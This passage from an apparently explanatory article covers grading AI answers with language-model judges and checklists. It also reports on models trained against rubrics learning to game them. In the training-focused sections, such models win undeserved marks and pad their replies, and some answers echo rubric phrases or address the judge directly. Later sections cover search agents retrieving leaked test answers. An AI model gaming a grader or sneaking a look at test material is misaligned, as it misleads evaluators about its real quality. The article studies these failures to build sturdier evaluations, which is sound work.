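**Kappa** = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the penalty item, each marker labels 6 answers in 100 as "met". Two markers who applied that label at random at the same rate would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, of the answers. The judge in the table does only slightly better, agreeing with the person on 92%. It misses four of the six answers that have the fault and penalizes four that don't. A judge that never applied the penalty would match the person 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

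*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives an example from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies that people rated on several scales. A program that gave every reply the same ratings matched the human ratings 60.0% of the time, while three language models that read the replies matched them 39% to 55% of the time.

Kappa depends on how common each mark is, so a judge with a kappa of 0.8 on one test isn't necessarily better than a judge with a kappa of 0.7 on another.

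### Repeated runs

Judges can be very consistent on narrow yes-or-no items. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 marked the same 30 answers five times. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 item judgements, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983.

Those answers explained how software works, and their checklist items often required a specific technical observation. Experts had also removed items that at least two of three reviewers considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The result may not hold for looser items about a prose argument. The broad verdicts on images in MMDeepResearch-Bench, for example, were much less repeatable.

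About four of the 510 judgements varied. Because *SWE Atlas* passes an answer only if it meets every item, even these few changes could have altered the result for as many as four of the 30 answers.

Some judges are also less consistent than others. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score news summaries from 1 to 5. Their measure of disagreement between runs ranged from near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. This makes verdicts repeatable, but a judge that misinterprets an item will then repeat the error every time.

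### Agreement between judges

Switching to a different judge usually changes more marks than rerunning the same one. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same 1,306 item judgements for *SWE Atlas*, the kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.84.

Agreement was much weaker on HealthBench, a test of chatbots' replies to medical questions. Han and Kim measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two judges. Their five judges had an alpha of 0.375 on items that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. These items can't include the facts of a particular case, so they probably require more judgment.

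Disagreement between judges might reveal unclear criteria, which a builder could then rewrite. Han and Kim tested this on HealthBench, the news summaries and a set of chat replies. They took the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, showed Claude Opus 5.5 the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, and had it rewrite the criteria. For comparison, Opus also rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

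On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting the other criteria had little effect, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. The judges' agreement with the experts' ratings did not improve. On the other two datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with the experts.

This could happen with the bus-fare checklist. Suppose the judges disagree about whether "the surge began once the trains stopped" meets the inference item. Rewriting the item to require the words "most of the rise" would make them all fail the answer, while a person would still pass it.

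Judges may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted mark. The table shows their average agreement on tests that use scales, measured with a version of kappa that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human marks |
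|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Part of the gap could come from inconsistent human marks, or from judges being systematically stricter than people. The errors themselves are stronger evidence that the judges share mistakes. When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among such judges would correct very few of these mistakes.

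### Agreement with people

Model judges agreed well with people on *SWE Atlas*. On 200 item judgements, kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Raghavendra and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 for the benchmark.

The results are weaker on RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers that teaching assistants marked against checklists for each question. RiceChem's checklists are more like the bus-fare checklist because their items check for specific content. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three language models matched the teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of items. These models were inexpensive, so a stronger judge might do better.

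People don't always agree with one another either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians marked each case, which was one item applied to one chatbot reply. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

About 78% of pairs of marks matched, but physicians marked items as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. That gives a low kappa of roughly 0.38. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. With marks this inconsistent, it would be hard to tell an excellent judge from a fairly good one.

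Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between items accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to the individual case, includes real differences between replies that met an item and replies that didn't. They therefore overstate the disagreement when they treat this share as its main source.

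Their finding about missing information is more useful to builders. When a conversation left out necessary context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. The bus-fare question could cause the same kind of disagreement if it asked about "the rise" without specifying December to June. Fixing such gaps would help only a little, since they explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

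Better instructions can also bring a judge closer to people, although the same change may not suit every model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two older models score student essays on several traits. They added context and three example essays, with a separate request for each trait. On one essay topic, GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, compared with separate requests alone. Llama 3.1's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. (A value of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the essays identically.)

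### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Grading by separate items doesn't necessarily produce more accurate totals. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods by how far their scores were from experts' scores. The graded material included student essays, answers to biology questions, responses to harmful requests and records of AI agents ordering DNA.

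| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One request containing the whole scoring guide | Largest and most consistent improvement |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the guide before grading | Underperformed |
| List of items | A yes-or-no request for each item, then a sum | No consistent advantage |
| Criteria decomposition | A model divides the guide into weighted parts | Consistently worse than simpler methods |
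| Prompt optimization | Software adjusts the instructions using model-written examples | Underperformed |

The single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automatic graders. Dev and colleagues suggest that the list of items, the method closest to a checklist, may still help smaller models or tasks with many criteria.

Lin likewise found that removing the criteria made no measurable difference to exam grades. But RAND tested older models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, and its biology set had only 48 answers. Its poor result for criteria decomposition is also weak evidence about items drawn from a checked reference answer, because that method had a model divide up a general scoring guide. RAND compared only total scores, so its results don't show whether items are useful for diagnosis.

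### When the score misses a bad answer

A judge can mark every checklist item correctly and still give a bad answer a high score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of chatbot replies, changing nothing else. They scored both versions with the checklists from three medical tests.

The most common result was a tie between the original reply and the damaged one. On HealthBench, the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost, which gives a score of 0.599 on a measure that counts a tie as half a win and where 0.5 is chance. HealthBench Professional barely distinguished the two versions. Its checklists average about two items per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so they probably cover the altered fact less often.

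Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error in the damaged reply would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses could do this, but dosage errors were among those the checklists detected least often, because the people who write them can't list every wrong number that might appear.

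Specific checklist items helped when they covered the right fact. On a separate set of difficult medical errors, one group of detailed checklists scored 0.792 on the same measure. Removing the items that checked facts lowered the score to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results. In 380 damaged replies that had tied with their originals, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the originals, but nobody verified whether those claims were wrong. For a multi-passage question, the judge could check claims against the supplied sources instead.

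*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* tests whether experts like the answers that score well on a checklist. Three AI systems each attempted 70 consulting tasks. Former consultants graded the 210 responses on about 15 yes-or-no checks per task and also rated five broader qualities from 0 to 3. The share of checks passed correlated strongly with the average rating, at 0.80.

The benchmark accepts a response if it passes at least 80% of the checks, has an average rating of at least 2.5 and has no rating of zero. Of the 59 responses that passed enough checks, 29 were accepted and 30 failed because of their ratings. Twelve of those 30 had just one quality rated below 2, and in nine of the 12 that quality was factual accuracy or the execution of the work, such as its calculations.

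The correlation between the share of checks passed and acceptance was 0.52. This figure is hard to interpret because acceptance was calculated with a formula that includes the checks, and no expert separately judged whether a client could use the work.

### What influences the verdicts

If a judge really compares an answer with a checklist item, changing either one in a way that matters should change the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the items, without the question or the answer. It did better than chance on both HealthBench and *ResearchRubrics*.

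This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some items are easier to meet than others. More answers will predictably pass "Reports the council's claim" than the inference item, and an accurate judge's verdicts would follow that pattern.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on HealthBench. In the first, a model wrote one answer to satisfy an item and another to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the answer stayed the same and a model reversed the item's meaning. The verdict changed for 16.8% of answers from one system and 32.2% of answers from another.

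The first result is more worrying than the second, because a judge can be correct to keep the same verdict after an item is reversed. For example, an answer that never says when most of the rise happened should fail both "Says that most of the rise followed the closure" and "Says that most of the rise came before the closure". Both tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model, as the judge and another small model to write the altered material. The results are a good reason to run the same tests on a current judge, but they don't show how it would perform.

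In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu gradually changed answers by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text, to see how the scores changed. They tested HealthBench and WildBench, which has more general questions.

Reversing statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If these slopes relate the score to the share of sentences changed, reversing a quarter of an answer's sentences would lower its score by about 0.10 on HealthBench and 0.14 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The score often fell by 25% only after irrelevant text affected more than 35% of the sentences.

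*RubricRobustness* treats the weak response to irrelevant text as a flaw. For a checklist of facts and conclusions, it is what one would expect, because a bus-fare answer still contains the correct inference after someone adds a paragraph about parking. A builder who wants concise answers needs an item for that. (Whether systems learn to exploit the omission is a separate problem.)

### How judging errors distort comparisons

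Suppose a judge passes 90% of the items that an answer really meets and 20% of the items it doesn't. If every item has the same weight and there are no penalties, the average score from the judge is:

**Judge's score** = 0.90 × true score + 0.20 × (1 − true score) = 0.20 + 0.70 × true score

| True score | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 |

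The judge scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low, which shrinks the gap between them. A true difference of 0.10 between two systems becomes 0.07 in the judge's scores. If those scores vary from question to question as much as the true scores do, a test needs about twice as many questions to detect the smaller difference, since (0.10 / 0.07)² is about 2.

The better system still scores higher on average, because a higher true score always produces a higher expected score from this judge. Comparing a single pair of answers is much less reliable. If one answer meets five of ten checklist items, another meets six, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will score the worse answer higher 21% of the time and give the two the same score 23% of the time. Over 400 questions, these random errors nearly cancel out, and the average gap is close to 0.07.

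Rankings survive this way only if the judge makes errors at similar rates for both systems. Suppose the weaker system writes so confidently that the judge passes 40% of the items it doesn't meet. Its true score of 0.50 then becomes:

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = **0.65**

This puts it ahead of the better system, which scores 0.62. Adding questions won't correct the ranking, because the error favors the same system every time. With these figures, the weaker system ranks higher once the judge passes more than 34% of its unmet items.

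Changing the judge between systems can cause the same problem. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's exact version and comparing only scores from the same version.

### Correcting scores with human marks

A builder can estimate the error rates by having people mark a random sample of the items that the judge has already marked. If the sample shows that the judge passes 90% of met items and 20% of unmet ones, reversing the formula gives:

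**Corrected score** = (judge's score − 0.20) / 0.70

The scores of 0.55 and 0.62 then return to 0.50 and 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 met and 100 unmet items, the corrected score of 0.50 would have a margin of error of about 0.07 from uncertainty about the two error rates alone. The correction also gets less precise as the judge gets worse. If a judge passed met and unmet items equally often, no correction could recover the true score.

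The sample should include answers from every system, so that the builder can see whether the error rates differ. In the example of the confident writer, a separate correction for that system would use its rate of 40%:

(0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = **0.50**

Penalty items and items with different weights may need their own error rates. A simpler method is to calculate each sampled answer's total from the human marks and from the judge's marks, then subtract the average difference (judge minus human) from the system's score. This difference must also be estimated separately for each system, since the same judge adds 0.05 to a true score of 0.50 but only 0.02 to one of 0.60.

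The questions sampled to check a judge should resemble those in the actual test. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that changes to a judge's instructions could pass the usual checks but reduce accuracy on another kind of material by up to 27.9%. A judge that does well on history essays may therefore need another check before it grades answers about bus ridership, and another after anyone rewrites the checklist.

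*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) ran a judge ten times and used disagreement between the runs to identify uncertain cases. Leaving those cases to people or a stronger model made the remaining grades more reliable.

People are probably a better choice than another model for reviewing uncertain verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, passing these verdicts from one model to another raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Repeating the judge's runs also won't expose a mistake that it makes every time. The builder still needs the random sample to find such mistakes, and can't estimate the overall error rates from the uncertain cases alone.

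## How answers earn marks they do not deserve

Random judging errors help some answers and hurt others. A system gains undeserved marks when some feature of its answers biases the errors in its favor, or when its score rises for a reason unrelated to the judge.

| What goes wrong | Bus-fare example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits an item that the answer doesn't meet | The answer mentions the rail closure, and the judge passes it on the inference | A person or a better judge marks the same items |
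| The judge marks every item correctly, but no item covers the fault | The answer says that the letter calls the closure permanent | A judge compares the answers without the checklist |
| The model has seen the checklist, the reference answer or the article behind them | The answer repeats the reference's sentence about 26,000 riders | Search records, or unpublished questions |

Some answers can earn undeserved marks by echoing the wording a checklist is likely to use. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing the reasoning. An answer may also address the judge directly to influence its verdict, so builders should tell the judge to treat everything in the answer as material to mark.

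### A full score for contradictory conclusions

Suppose a long Answer D reports the council's claim, quotes all three chart values and gives the date of the rail closure. It says the sources don't support crediting free fares with the whole rise, because most of the rise followed the closure. A later paragraph says the figures prove that free fares explain the whole rise, and the last sentence says free fares had no effect.

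D's three conclusions cannot all be true, but D contains everything the five positive items require, so a judge who checks the items one at a time can correctly mark all five as met. The penalty item then deducts 2 points, which gives D the same score as Answer A, a sound answer that quotes no figures. Without its last sentence, D would still contradict itself but would get full marks, because the penalty covers only the claim of no effect.

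A builder could add another penalty, "Gives incompatible conclusions about free fares without choosing between them", worth -3 points to cancel the credit for the conclusion.

| Answer | No penalty items | Original penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, but no figures | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: adds that free fares had no effect | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| D: all three conclusions | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| D without its last sentence | 10 | 10 | 7 |

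Without careful wording, the new item will penalize honest uncertainty. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, has a marking rule that could be adapted. It counts a contradiction only when an answer makes two definite, incompatible claims and retracts neither. Hedges such as "possibly" don't count, and neither does an alternative that the answer later rejects. An answer would therefore not lose marks for saying that free fares may explain part of the rise but that the sources can't show how much.

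In *RubricAtlas*, which grades financial reports, a triggered penalty sets the score for the affected part of the analysis to zero instead of subtracting points. If the checklist requires a comparison with named competitors and a report compares the company with an industry average, the report gets no points for the comparison, even if it passes the other checks. Either kind of penalty works only for faults that the builder thought of.

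### Training a model against checklists

Few systems would write Answer D by chance, but reinforcement learning can push a model toward answers like it. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge marks them against a checklist, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model learns to do whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answers.

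In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results but was not used in training.

The researchers made two comparisons to separate judging errors from omissions in the checklist. In the first, the panel marked the same answers against the same checklists as the training judge, so any difference in marks had to come from the judges. In the second, judges from the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the checklist and once without it. If the panel prefers the trained model only when it uses the checklist, the checklist is probably missing something that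 matters.

The weak judge's errors made up a growing share of the model's apparent progress. Among items that this judge had just started to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Part of that increase could have occurred without the judge making more errors, since fewer new credits are genuine once real improvement slows. But the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, also peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

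The wrongly credited items fell into three groups of similar size:

| The judge's mistake | Share | Bus-fare example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Passes the chart item when the answer omits March |
| Fills in something the answer left unsaid | 34.6% | Passes the inference because the answer gives the closure date and the June figure |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Passes the inference because the answer discusses trains |

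The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the different types in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore helps a lot, but it still needs checklist items that each require one explicit thing.

Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical model's answers better by the checklist but worse overall. When the panel used the checklist, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised the ratings for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

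Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the checklists may explain this. They classified 12,956 items and found that presence items, which an answer satisfies by including specified content, held 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of presence items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Items that forbid something or require the judge to verify a fact held only 8.6% of the weight, and the share of those satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The bus-fare checklist isn't much better balanced. Its five positive items are all presence items and hold 10 of the 12 points if the penalty counts as 2.

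This explanation is plausible, but no run tested it by changing the balance. Each setting had only one training run, and no human checked the panel's preferences between the two models. Later results suggest that the reversal depends on the subject and the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained other models against checklists and had two judges compare answers without a checklist. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model.

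All of this evidence is about training. A model faces much less pressure to game the score if it has not trained on such checklists and answers a test once without seeing its marks, because it gets no feedback about which habits earn marks. Its developers bring back some of that pressure if they keep choosing whichever version scores highest on the same test.

### How easy items make up for a missed essential one

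*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missing hard one.

Checklist items that may each be reasonable can together put a worse answer ahead of a better one. Suppose the builder of the bus-fare checklist adds six background details worth 1 point each, such as the month when free fares began. A longer version of Answer C includes all six, along with the council's claim, the chart values and the closure, but never addresses how much free fares explain. It scores 10 out of 16, or 0.63. Answer A includes none of the six details but gets the inference and the conclusion right, and it scores 8 out of 16, or 0.50.

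The researchers found the same incentive in medical checklists before they trained anything. They edited a model's answers to 300 cases and marked them again. Mentioning one more relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. An answer that replaced its key recommendation with an extra medical term would therefore score higher.

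They then trained Qwen3-4B with several scoring rules. The table shows two HealthBench scores, both marked by another language model. Coverage uses detailed items written for each case, and appropriateness uses physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer clearly states an urgent referral.

| Scoring rule in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
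| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped items, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but made appropriateness much worse. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model's reply was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

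Grouping items so that a group earned credit only if every item in it was met recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, without rewording the items. A failure clause is a penalty that cancels a whole group's credit. Adding these clauses to the rewritten groups gained another 2.3 points, but repeated runs varied by about that much, so the benefit is uncertain.

Grouping helps because an item earns few points unless the rest of its group holds too. In a weighted sum, the bus-fare conclusion is always worth 3 points. Suppose instead that it belongs to an 8-point group with the inference and the penalty, and that the three are independent. If a model gets the inference right 20% of the time and avoids the penalty 90% of the time, adding the conclusion gains 8 × 0.20 × 0.90, or about 1.4 points on average. If it gets the inference right 90% of the time, the gain rises to about 6.5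 points. Training then rewards the model more for completing the argument than for adding an isolated caution.

The grouped method still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model also missed most of the detailed requirements. Because the group scores are added up, extra material still earned marks, and answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. In science, grouping the original items recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the goal, the grouped method scored 61.1, slightly below the weighted sum's 62.9.

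The last row of the table weakens the case for scoring items separately, because a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score did as well on appropriateness as the rewritten groups. A developer might therefore train on one overall score and keep the separate items for diagnosis.

Grouping also depends on the checklist having the right items. When the original penalty is in the same group as the inference and the conclusion, Answer D's score falls from 0.80 to 0.33, but the answer gets full marks again without its last sentence.

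### Dropping items during training

Another way to stop a model from exploiting particular checklist items is to make them less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each checklist's items at every training step. They marked all the answers to a question on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. The final evaluation used the full checklist.

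They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and during training had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the models' answers to separate test questions. Late in training, dropping items raised the scores Claude gave by up to 3 points on the medical test and 7 points on ResearchQA. But for the smallest model, dropping half the items made no difference on the medical test.

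The scores still fell after their peak. On ResearchQA, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of the items dropped during training, and 16.4 with 50% dropped. Stopping early would have helped more, since the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4 late in training.

Finding the peak normally requires a better judge, which cost 20 times as much to use in this study. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the checklist. In every run, the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of the point when that probability stopped catching up with the probability assigned with the checklist in view.

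Near-duplicate items weaken dropout. If "Mentions the rail closure" and "Says the trains stopped" each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the model usually still earns marks for the same fact. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried removing similar items together, which improved the scores further.

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge. But it can't penalize a fault that no checklist item covers, and it is no use for grading finished answers.

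### Repairing checklists against adversarial answers

A checklist's builder can look for omissions by trying to write a bad answer that gets full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called RubricArmor. In each of up to seven rounds, one model writes an answer that should pass every item but has a serious defect. One judge confirms that the answer passes, and another confirms the defect. A repair model then changes the checklist. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid items are intact.

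In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original checklist covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the system adds an item about the location. For the bus-fare question, an attacker might write Answer D without its last sentence, and adding the penalty for incompatible conclusions would fix the checklist.

The researchers tested the checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Counting ties as half, checklists that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.11% of the time, compared with 77.09% for the repaired ones. Both parts of the attack contributed to this gain. Looking for weaknesses without writing out an answer raised the figure to only 71.69%, and writing answers without trying to exploit the checklist raised it to 72.80%.

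The gain is useful, but nearly a quarter of the comparisons are still wrong. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged the defects and made the repairs, so a mistake it doesn't detect could survive every round. The process needs several model calls per round for every question. A repair can also be too specific to help much, because few answers will contain the error it targets, such as placing Paris in Asia.

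For multi-passage questions, the builder can give the attacker the sources and ask for answers that misreport them. This would test the checks for the closure date and the chart values against realistic errors, such as a March figure with two digits swapped. A person should still review the repairs, because an item written to reject one bad answer may also reject a good one.

### Adjusting for length

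If longer answers collect more items by covering everything, a builder can subtract points for length. A simple version is:

**Adjusted score** = score − slope × (length − typical length)

The slope is how much the score tends to rise with length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates it from a random third of its open-ended questions. The typical length is the median length of answers from ten models, which was 1,151 characters for one set of cases. Adjusted scores can't fall below 0 but can exceed 1, and an answer with a safety-critical error stays at 0 however short it is.

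Suppose bus-fare answers are typically 500 characters long and the slope is 0.02 per 100 characters. Answer D, which has 1,500 characters, drops from 0.80 to 0.60. But a complete and correct answer of that length also drops, from 1.00 to 0.80. A careless answer of 100 characters that earned 0.10 rises to 0.18.

Adjusting scores for length makes sense only if length itself earns marks, and there is little sign that it does for models that haven't trained on checklists. In Lin's exam study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of the required points is usually both longer and better. If so, subtracting points for length would have penalized completeness.

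Other studies also found little evidence that length inflates scores. Padding reports did not detectably raise their *RubricAtlas* scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the models' scores differed from human scores mainly because the models were stricter or more lenient overall, not because they rewarded length too much. When Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) adjusted the scores of AI research assistants in *NOEVERA* to a standard length of 1,240 words, every score changed by less than 0.01 and the ranking stayed the same.

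Training can make answers much longer, but shortening them may not fix the underlying problem. In the medical experiment on grouping, halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but barely improved their appropriateness. Training can also shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training against checklists cut the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, but still warns that short answers can take shortcuts.

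Length adjustment is therefore more useful as a check than as part of the score. If it changes the ranking, someone should read the long answers to find out what the extra text contains. If readers need a short answer, the question can include a word limit.

### Leaked test material

A model that can search the web may find the answer instead of working it out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked for this on six medical tests, most of them multiple-choice. Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older tests, were on the web. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer.

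They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the estimate is rough because it compares different questions instead of rerunning the same ones with the leaked pages blocked. On MedMCQA, the main system tested got 97.5% right when it found the answer, but 61.7% when it found the question's wording or source passage without the answer. The system may have come across more of this material on harder questions because it searched longer, so reading the material probably didn't make it less accurate.

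A system may also find the published article a checklist was based on. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether research systems can find and organize the papers that an expert survey covers. Across 504 runs, systems retrieved the survey 119 times, and one system accounted for 77 of these. The retrievals were concentrated among the weakest systems, so finding the survey didn't guarantee a good result.

DeepResearch Bench II blocks its source articles. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, an item scores -1 if a system's report supports it with a sentence that cites a blocked article. A system that reads the article but cites something else avoids the penalty.

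When a multi-passage question supplies all its sources, the builder can simply turn off web search to keep systems from finding the test material online. On MedMCQA, turning off search lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 72.5%, but much of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate medical information. A bus-fare question doesn't have this problem, because the supplied passages contain everything needed to answer it. For questions that require a search, limiting systems to a fixed collection of pages can keep the test material out of reach. *DRBench Pro* provides a saved copy of Wikipedia for this purpose and never shows the systems its checklists.

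Turning off search doesn't help if a model has already trained on the published reference answer or checklist. Keeping test questions private helps prevent this. Guha Neogi and colleagues sealed 33 test tasks before they finished developing their system, and outside researchers wrote another 15 afterward. The system led a comparable one by 0.18 overall and by 0.14 on the outside researchers' tasks. With so few tasks, the smaller lead could be chance, but it suggests that most of the advantage didn't come from fitting the system to its builders' questions.

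A review of that same test removed six items that rewarded using a tool instead of using the evidence correctly. When a test is private, only its builders can find such faults, because outsiders can't inspect the items. Private questions also need replacing when they leak, and writing a checklist by hand, like those in *ResearchRubrics*, takes about 28 hours.

A benchmark builder can publish some questions with their full checklists, so that outsiders can criticize them, and keep a similar set private. If a new model does much better on the published set than on the private one, while older models do equally well on both, the new model has probably seen the published material.
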